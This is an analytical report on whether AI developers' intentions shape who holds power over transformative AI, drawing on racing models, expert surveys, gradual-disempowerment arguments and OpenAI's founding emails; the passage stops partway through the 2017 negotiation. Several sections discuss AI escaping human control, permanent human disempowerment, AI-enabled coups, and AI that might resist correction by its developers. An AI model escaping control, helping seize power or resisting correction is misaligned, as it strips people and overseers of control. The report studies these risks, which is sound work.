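# Do the intentions of AI developers affect who holds power over transformative AI?

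## What the question asks and what is needed to judge it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A few companies are trying to build it, and several have published what they hope it will do for the world. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, and its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promises in *Our principles* to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". This report judges a conclusion that people may draw from such statements, which is that AI is safe in the hands of people who mean well and that such people should therefore lead.

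A similar view guides Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that if careful people decline to build AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian powers get the technology, while building too fast is reckless. So Anthropic tries to build carefully and succeed commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that a careful company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead of them. But Amodei does not rely on good character alone. He says the risks depend on the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it", and the sequel proposes legislation.

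In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. Karpf still concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation, because good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways". Karpf and Amodei disagree about how much Amodei's sincerity matters for everyone else.

### Three answers

If intentions decide the distribution of power, then whoever builds transformative AI ends up with roughly the arrangement they wanted, and getting a good arrangement is mostly a matter of choosing leaders of good character. Hardly anyone defends this view explicitly, but the claim that AI is safe with well-meaning people depends on something close to it, because good intentions protect nobody unless they affect the outcome.

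The opposite view is that intentions make no difference. Ben Rhodes (2026) describes this view in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* and calls it a myth. According to Rhodes, AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say that a race with China rules out stopping. Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, raises the possibility that the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) may favor concentrated power and "defy any good solutions". This is harder to dismiss. If companies and the government could in fact act differently, the excuses Rhodes describes would be false, but Dai's worry would remain because a kind winner and a greedy one would face the same economics.

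Another possible answer is that intentions matter under some conditions. This is the most plausible answer, but also the easiest one to use to avoid taking a position, since almost any outcome is compatible with it. It is informative only if the conditions are specified, such as how large a lead the developer has or which laws bind it.

### Intentions, control and benefits

Here, a developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, together with the people who direct it. Its intention is what it aims to bring about, its stated intention is what it tells others it aims for, and the outcome is what happens. The stated intention can differ from the actual one because the developer is insincere, deceives itself or speaks vaguely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes technology companies for marketing their work as "benefiting humanity" without acknowledging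 how much human experience varies. A company could sincerely hold that aim without specifying what would count as failing to achieve it.

Structure, meaning laws, ownership, competition and dependencies, limits what anyone can achieve, whatever they intend. Intentions can also change. Altman's principles include one named "Adaptability", under which OpenAI expects to revise its positions and can imagine trading some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. This is candid, but it means that even a sincere statement is a poor forecast of what the company will want in five years.

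The distribution of power covers two things that people often confuse, shares of control and shares of benefits. A share of control is a say over how AI is built or used that its holder can exercise against the developer's wishes. A share of benefits is income, services or access that come from AI, with or without any say over it. If a company gave everyone on Earth free use of its best model, students could learn from it and small firms could run on it, so the benefits would spread very widely. But only the company could change the model, and it could start charging or cut off a country whenever it chose. The users would depend on goodwill, which is a powerful party's willingness to benefit others who cannot compel it to.

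Such a world could combine wide benefits with an extreme concentration of power, where one person or a small group can decide important matters without needing others' consent or help. Altman's principles separate the two, since OpenAI wants both to give everyone access and to put "key decisions about AI" through democratic processes. The document is fairly specific about access (easy-to-use systems, a lot of computing power, more data centers) but describes no procedure by which the public would make a decision that OpenAI disliked.

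### What controlling a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Control over it has at least five parts, and no single group holds all of them.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and retrain it. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers. A developer can instead release open weights, which anyone may download and run, but it cannot take them back.

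Control of the computers also matters, because a copy of the weights is useless without them. Developers own some of their data centers and rent a lot of capacity from cloud companies, which buy specialized chips from a few suppliers. The United States government restricts where those chips may go. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and the government therefore each have some power over developers.

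The developer controls training almost entirely, since its staff choose what the model learns and which behavior to reward. It also writes the terms of use, which determine who may use the model and for what, though a large customer may be able to negotiate them.

Law stands above the other four parts, at least on paper, because a state can forbid a training run or order a company to change a product. The European Union and California impose some duties on developers by statute. The notable recent step at the federal level in the United States was voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it partly as "Police yourselves".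 According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment is only "morally binding", and no public authority receives reports under it or can impose sanctions.

Opinion polls suggest that many Americans want more than this. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one in which 57% favored immediate federal regulation. The slowness of political institutions is a further obstacle. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello. Of the five parts, law could most plausibly give ordinary citizens a share of control, but the United States currently has little law on AI.

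### Whose wishes the AI follows

If AI does more of the work, its own dispositions start to affect who holds power. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of alignment as making AI systems act in accordance with human "intentions or values". The difference between intentions and values is important here, because intent-aligned AI reliably does what its operators want, whether or not it is good, while value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own and may refuse its operators.

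An intent-aligned AI's actions reflect the character of its operator. A ruler who once needed thousands of willing officials would need only the AI. A value-aligned AI, though, might refuse the ruler's orders. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* leans toward intent alignment, calling for systems "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". Anthropic's principles for Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), count an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes.

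Current models combine obedience with values that limit it. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points out that ChatGPT declines to design poisons even when an OpenAI employee asks. It is unclear how much such values restrain the developer, which chose them and controls the training that could replace them, so the model's refusals last only as long as the developer allows. Outsiders would also struggle to check a model's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* notes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and that measurements of it are subjective at best.

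Both kinds assume that somebody succeeded in giving the AI the dispositions they intended. According to *Relative Principals*, this can fail when people specify the objective wrongly or when the AI has information that the people directing it lack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes widespread concern that AI may pursue goals nobody meant to give it. The extreme case is what Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. They stress that the AI need not be hostile for this to happen.

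In that event, no developer's intention settles who holds power, because developers no longer have any control to share with the world or keep for themselves. Perhaps a superintelligent system would adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions that hope because it depends on two assumptions: that intelligent minds converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that the system would then act on them.

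A developer's care does affect how likely AI is to escape human control. But the question of which humans hold power arises only if some humans do, so everything below assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI stays under human direction. That assumption may prove false. Besides escape, Sienicki and Sienicki list harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment as routes to catastrophe, and keeping AI obedient prevents none of them.

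### Varying one thing at a time

We can tell the three answers apart by varying the developer's intention while holding the surrounding structure fixed, then varying the structure while holding the intention fixed. If intentions decide the outcome, replacing a well-meaning developer with a selfish one changes it a great deal under every realistic structure. If intentions make no difference, the replacement changes almost nothing under any structure. If they matter conditionally, the size of the change depends on the structure.

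The swap alone cannot show whether good intentions are enough. The argument "We mean well, so it is safe for us to lead" holds only if $f(\text{good}, s)$ is acceptable under every structure $s$ the developer is likely to meet. It fails if a well-meaning leader would still end up with unchecked power in even one realistic structure, no matter how much worse a selfish leader would have been.

Safety rules are a rough example of the swap. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same markets under the same federal law. In an interview that Austin quotes, Altman distinguished OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails from Anthropic's by saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits and for people's agency. These different aims probably lead to different products, but they don't change who makes the decision. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make it. An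 intention can therefore change what a powerful company does without changing how control is distributed.

Amodei has offered outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without such force, he argues, the evaluators will gradually come under the company's influence, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Karpf therefore expects the same wish for scrutiny to work only when the government enforces it. This is an argument from analogy, so it gives a reason to expect capture but does not demonstrate it.

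In real cases, $i$ and $s$ affect each other. Developers lobby over the laws that will bind them, which lets $i$ alter $s$, and a race favors people who are willing to compete, which lets $s$ select $i$. Nobody can run a clean experiment to separate the two, so the answer has to rely on comparisons between imperfect cases, with a numerical model to check the reasoning.

### How seriously experts take the risk

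In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, including power centralization. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralization.

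For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something of similar weight such as "authoritarian lock-in". They did this once for business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once supposing that organizations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

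| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual [95% interval] | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | between 5% and 10% |

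Asked separately for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These figures are specialists' estimates. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practiced forecasters do. The category is also broad. Its full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so the 18% covers both a world where a few people decide everything and one where a few people only get very rich.

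The last column shows that pragmatic efforts cut the estimated risk from competitive dynamics by about ten points and from power centralization by about seven, although the two start close together. The intervals are wide and each expert may have pictured different policies, so the difference deserves only modest weight. It does fit participants' written reasons, which emphasize economies of scale in computing and commercial and political power reinforcing each other. One expert gave a structural explanation, calling power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the entities that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The experts judged scenarios that differed in how much effort organizations and governments made, not in how kind or greedy developers were, so the survey doesn't test the effect of intentions.

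## How a developer's aims could reach, or fail to reach, the distribution of power

A developer that sincerely wants transformative AI to leave power in many hands can decide the outcome only if it reaches the front of the field, still holds that aim once there, and prevails over governments, rivals and anyone else who wants something different. A selfish developer must meet the same conditions to get its way. To judge how much a developer's character matters, we therefore first need a rough estimate of how likely any developer is to meet them.

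### Where an aim can get lost

Reaching the front of AI development takes enormous amounts of money, chips and talent, and it favors people who badly want to win. People who find the race distasteful tend to stay out or drop out, so the remaining leaders will be more ambitious than average even if competing doesn't change anyone. This is an inference, and there is little direct evidence of how ambitious AI leaders are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the people most willing to abandon safety may arrive first. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. The survey shows that careless people take part, but not that they win. A developer cannot choose who else enters the race, even though it can decide whether to enter and how fast to go.

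A developer that has taken the lead may no longer have the aim it started with. Investors or a board can replace its leaders, employees who shared the original aim can leave, and power may change the people who hold it. Competition can also change a developer's conduct even if the same people remain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. Participants in a simplified game have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, so the experiment can't show how a real company would behave. It does suggest that a company's caution while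 it leads is weak evidence of how it would act if it fell behind.

Even a developer that still holds its original aim when it builds transformative AI can lose control of the outcome. A government can take over the project or forbid it. Thieves can copy the weights, and a rival can build an equally capable model a few months later and use it for opposite ends. The developer can guard its weights, choose its partners and slow down, but it has no army, so it cannot stop a state that uses force.

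Anything that weakens the link between a developer's intentions and the distribution of power reduces the influence of bad intentions as well as good ones, so it can benefit everyone else. For example, a legislature that overrules a selfish developer may spread power more widely than the developer would have.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let $q$ be the chance that the developer's aim decides the outcome. When it does, power spreads widely with chance $g$ if the aim is good and $b$ if it is bad. When it does not, the surrounding structure decides, and power spreads widely with chance $s$ whatever the developer wanted. So

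$$P(\text{wide}\mid\text{good}) = qg + (1-q)s, \qquad P(\text{wide}\mid\text{bad}) = qb + (1-q)s.$$

The effect of intention is the difference between the two, $q(g-b)$. Raising $s$ by $\Delta s$ adds $(1-q)\Delta s$ whichever developer leads.

Suppose a developer has a 0.7 chance of reaching the front, a 0.6 chance of keeping its aim if it gets there, and a 0.5 chance of prevailing after that. The chance that its aim decides the outcome is then $q = 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.21$. Suppose also that the chance of power spreading widely is $g = 0.9$ if a good aim prevails, since a well-meaning developer may still blunder or find it hard to give up power, and $b = 0.1$ if a bad aim prevails. Replacing a bad aim with a good one then adds $0.21 \times 0.8$, or about 0.17, to the overall chance that power spreads widely. Let $s$ be the chance that power spreads widely when the developer's aim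 doesn't decide the outcome. Laws or other checks that raised $s$ from 0.2 to 0.5 would add about 0.24. If $q$ were 0.8 instead, the good aim would add 0.64 and the checks only 0.06.

| Chance that power spreads widely | Good aim, $s = 0.2$ | Bad aim, $s = 0.2$ | Good aim, $s = 0.5$ | Bad aim, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.21$ | 35% | 18% | 58% | 42% |
| $q = 0.8$ | 76% | 12% | 82% | 18% |

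When $q$ is low, a selfish developer in the better structure (42%) leaves the world better off than a well-meaning one in the worse structure (35%). Whether the developer is selfish or well-meaning matters far more than anything else in the table when $q$ is high. With these values of $g$ and $b$, intention has a larger effect than this reform once $q$ exceeds about 0.27.

Intentions therefore matter most where checks are weakest. This is a problem for the argument "we mean well, so it is safe for us to lead", because a developer's good character can do much for the rest of us only if little stands in the developer's way, which is also when a mistake about that character does the most harm. Someone certain that the developer means well should prefer a weakly checked world ($q = 0.8$, $s = 0.2$) to a better checked one ($q = 0.21$, $s = 0.5$), because it gives 76% rather than 58%. But anyone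 less than about 63% sure should prefer the better checked world. The threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers, but one exists whenever weaker checks help both good and bad developers.

The model multiplies the three chances, which is correct only if each is conditional on the previous steps. Someone who estimates them separately may miss that they depend on each other. For example, a large lead makes it easier both to keep an aim that requires sacrifice and to resist rivals. If 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 are separate estimates and we know nothing about how they are related, $q$ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the effect of intention anything from 0 to 0.4.

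In the model, well-meaning and selfish developers also have the same $q$, although ruthlessness may help in a race. If the selfish developer had $q = 0.5$ and the well-meaning one still had 0.21, the gap between them at $s = 0.5$ would grow from 0.17 to 0.28, because the selfish one would more often get past checks that usually work.

Developers can also change $q$ and $s$. A company that builds a bigger lead raises its own $q$, and whoever later takes over the company inherits the higher $q$. A company that supports good laws raises $s$. If $s$ were 0.3 after a well-meaning developer's lobbying but 0.2 after a selfish one's, the total effect of intention (at $q = 0.21$) would be about 0.25 instead of 0.17. Good aims may therefore matter partly because they lead a developer to strengthen checks that hold even after it has lost the lead or changed its mind.

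### What a race does to careful teams

A 0.7 chance of reaching the front may be too high for a developer that takes its time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the classic analysis, models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precautions $p$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - p$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

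Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity toward the others. At $e = 0$ the team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all of them take precautions $p$, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $pe$ to it, so it expects to gain $\varepsilon pe/\mu$. On the other hand, it will now cause a disaster slightly more often in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

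$$\frac{pe}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(or complete safety, if this comes to 1 or more). This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

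| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely in the model when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they know none. With full knowledge, the most capable team wins, but it takes precautions of only $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up and $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. If it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With maximum enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.3, the winner's precautions are only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance that it causes a disaster.

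This partly supports Amodei's view that careful developers should be ahead, since a team with a large lead can be careful without losing the race. But all the teams in the model have the same preferences, so the leader is careful because of its lead, and any other team with that lead would be equally careful. Motives matter in the model through enmity between teams. The runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be, so even a leader with no ill will toward its rivals has to take fewer precautions if the team behind it would hate to lose.

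The leader could also refuse to race. Suppose there are two teams with maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, and the leader insists on complete safety. The runner-up can then win with precautions just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. On these assumptions, the leader makes the world safer but loses any say over what happens with the AI. A developer that cares about both safety and the distribution of power may have to choose between them.

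The model's weakest assumption is probably that precautions only slow a team down. A company whose AI behaves unpredictably may lose customers, so some safety work may help a developer compete. The model also assumes one race, one winner and no government, and it covers the risk of an accident rather than who holds power afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues regard it as a simple starting point and suggest that teams could escape the pressure to cut precautions by building trust, merging or making agreements.

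In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much one company's restraint achieves. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. All three would lose everything in a catastrophe, but a company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Each company considers only its own third of the danger that its speed creates for all three. Gan sets up the model so that companies racing freely devote 50% of their computing power to this research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. These are scenario values, not estimates.

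If one company cuts its research to almost nothing (0.06%), its rivals slow down only to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same level, the risk would be 6%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule does. Gan also varies the number of competitors while keeping their motives the same, and finds that their behavior changes greatly. Two companies would each spend 11% and run a 53% risk, while four would each spend 95%, the model's maximum, and run an 81% risk.

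Motives still matter in Gan's model if all three companies share them. If each company counted the full danger its research creates for the other two as well as for itself, but kept competing for the prize, research would fall from 50% to 3.1% and the risk from 75% to 33%. A single company that did this alone would have much less influence.

Gan chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that companies would race at 50%, which means the model cannot show that real companies hurry because of this competition. The results also depend on the assumed danger. Competition for the prize accounts on average for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, but 44% if the risk is 25%. The advantage of a rule that binds everyone over restraint by one company seems less sensitive to these assumptions, because it requires only that rivals have something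 to gain by going faster.

### Power without the need for helpers

Competition lowers $q$, but AI may also raise it. People who seize power have always needed other people's help. Soldiers must be willing to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even autocrats need some popular support, or at least acquiescence. An AI that could fight, administer and do research would remove much of this need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a state.

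The history of weapons provides a loose precedent. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) draw on research by McInnes and colleagues about bronze and iron. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power became centralized. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth spread out again. AI soldiers would tend to centralize power, as bronze did, because their owner could field an army without recruiting anyone.

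In the numerical illustration, this mainly affects the chance of prevailing. If that chance rose from 0.5 to 1 and the others stayed the same, $q$ would double to 0.42 and the effect of intention would double to about 0.34. But the added power goes to whoever commands the AI, which may be a president, a general or a faction inside the company rather than the developer's leadership. A developer that doesn't want to seize power could therefore still build the means for someone else to seize it.

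A skeptic can reply that a coup needs more than a capable model. The group would need a big lead in AI, since defenders would have AI too. It would also need machines that can act in the physical world, or AI already installed in the armed forces, and it would still depend on chips and electricity that other people supply. This is a good reply while several developers have similarly capable AI and armies keep people in charge of weapons. It gets weaker if one developer pulls far ahead or governments hand military tasks to AI without safeguards.

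Even when intent alignment works perfectly, it adds to the problem of concentrated power. If an intent-aligned AI is far more capable than any human, its operators become far more powerful than any human has been. A law could restrict who may operate it and for what purpose. But if the operators broke the law, the AI would help them, as a police force would if it put its leader's wishes above the rules. Other people would have to stop the operators, who could defeat them more easily with the AI's help.

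This danger also lasts longer than the danger of AI that escapes control. Once engineers learn how to make AI follow its operators, the risk of escape should fall. The risk that operators abuse an obedient AI continues for as long as the AI exists, because operators change their minds, retire and die. In this argument, the first operator's good intentions only delay abuse. If the first operator is entirely benevolent but each year there is a 2% chance that someone dangerous takes control, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The 2% is arbitrary, but even a small yearly chance adds up, and a single failure is enough when nothing limits the damage.

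One alternative is AI that refuses to serve anyone's bid for power. The most serious objection is that an AI that resists takeover by bad people might also resist correction by good ones. If its developers got its values slightly wrong, they would have built the kind of system that alignment research tries to prevent. Several operators of obedient AI might instead keep one another in check, but it's unclear whether this balance would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an attack by AI could be gradual, hidden and easy to deny.

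### Losses of power that nobody intends

In the cases discussed so far, someone wanted the outcome, or at least wanted to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates deliberate misuse from two kinds of harm that need no bad intention. An AI may pursue the wrong goals even though its developers meant well, or many people's ordinary decisions may combine into a result that none of them chose. Grey and Segerie put concentration of power in this last category, but acknowledge that real cases usually mix several causes.

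Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well today mainly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. People also steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but this matters less. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending is around 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. States have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers.

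If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will come under pressure to use it, and those that keep people in charge will be outcompeted. Most income then no longer goes to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in each area to speed up changes in the others until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect what happens.

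No one in this scenario has to seek power, and every AI could be doing what its operator asked. A well-meaning developer could refuse to automate some decisions, but another company would sell the service. People might even be rich for a while. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where people live well on dividends or government payments but lose their influence over the economy.

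A natural objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same companies would be shaping the politics and culture through which people would have to respond. This shows only that resistance could fail. The process is gradual by definition, so for years people would still have votes, wages and the ability to strike. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their influence. Mass unemployment could provoke a political crisis or destroy the demand that pays for data centers, and either might interrupt that progress.

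Gradual disempowerment implies a lower $q$ than a coup does, because competition overrides everyone's aims. It also implies a falling $s$, because the structure that used to spread power stops doing so. To prevent a coup with its own AI, a well-meaning developer only has to refrain from attempting one and stop others from using the AI for that purpose. Restraint is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the process continues even if that developer takes no part.

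Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from the economics of oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. Countries that live off oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because they don't rely on them for revenue, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect everywhere. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people, and governments would come to depend on taxing AI firms. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil. As the corporate share rose, a government would gain less and less from schools or healthy workers.

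Drago and Laine write that most people would then, at best, rely on charity from the powerful. People without any leverage depend completely on goodwill, so the aims of whoever controls the AI would matter more to them than any employer's or politician's aims do now, even though the powerful would have every incentive to neglect them.

The argument is also most open to attack in its comparison with oil, because resource wealth does not always lead rulers to neglect their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had one autocrat in power from the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by how much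 rulers feared for their survival rather than by how kind they were. They find that threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Norway, which already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil, did better still and has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Drago and Laine accept these cases but argue that AI is a harder test. Oil's owners have a reason to develop the rest of the economy because oil runs out, and AI doesn't run out. Surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could also make revolt hopeless, which would remove the fear that seems to have worked in Oman. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. This fits other research they cite, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that already had fairly high levels of democracy avoided the damage.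 If AI follows the same pattern, citizens would do better to secure their say over it while governments and companies still need their work.

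## Whether a stated intention can be relied on: the founders of OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely read what a company's leaders wrote to each other when they promised to benefit humanity. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk, who founded it with Altman and others in 2015, sued his former partners in 2024, and the case made years of their private emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints some of the court exhibits. OpenAI (2024) published more emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges both sets by date. Each side in a lawsuit picks documents that help it, so the emails are not a neutral sample, and parts of several are redacted.

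### The argument for getting there first

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it seemed good for someone other than Google to build it first. (Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory.) Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, with start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked. The project would also support regulation. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

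The argument is stronger than it looks in a short email. If several rich companies are already working on AI, one group's refusal to join them does not stop the work and only removes people who care about the result. The newcomer only needs to be better than whoever would otherwise win, and it may not even need to be that. In 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* in which many AI agents of about equal capability "could keep any one bad actor in check". On that view, a second strong company helps, whatever its character, because it breaks a monopoly.

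The main objection is that each well-meaning entrant adds a competitor. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows how quickly OpenAI became one. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and the founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Ten weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to offer recruits more. He also wanted the company to feel a sense of urgency. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is at its maximum and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. To keep it at 50%, the newcomer's arrival would have to reduce enmity by a third. Musk's emails about DeepMind do not suggest that OpenAI's arrival reduced enmity.

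Whether entering is worthwhile depends on how much better the newcomer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google alone would have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and that if it did, there would be a 30% chance that power spread widely. The chance of both is 27%. Now suppose that a newcomer has a 20% chance of winning, and that if it won and disaster was avoided, the chance of power spreading widely would be 80%. Its entry raises the average chance of wide power, once disaster is avoided, from 30% to 40%, so entering is worthwhile as long as the chance of avoiding disaster stays above 67.5% despite the extra competition. But if the newcomer overestimates itself and the 80% should be 40%, the chance of avoiding disaster has to stay above about 84%. The case for entering therefore depends heavily on the newcomer's opinion of its own character, and Altman gives no reason in his email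 for thinking that Google would do worse.

Other people can also use the argument against whoever used it last. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader has the same reason to build AI themselves. Altman's premise that nobody can stop AI becomes more accurate as more people act on it.

### The 2017 negotiation

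OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By the summer of 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computers they needed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that this would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. In 2015 Elon Musk had promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not provide. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he invested $38 million in the first years.

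In July, Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, add a for-profit company from 2018, and become a government project at a later date, which he marked with two question marks. In August, an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of negotiation followed.

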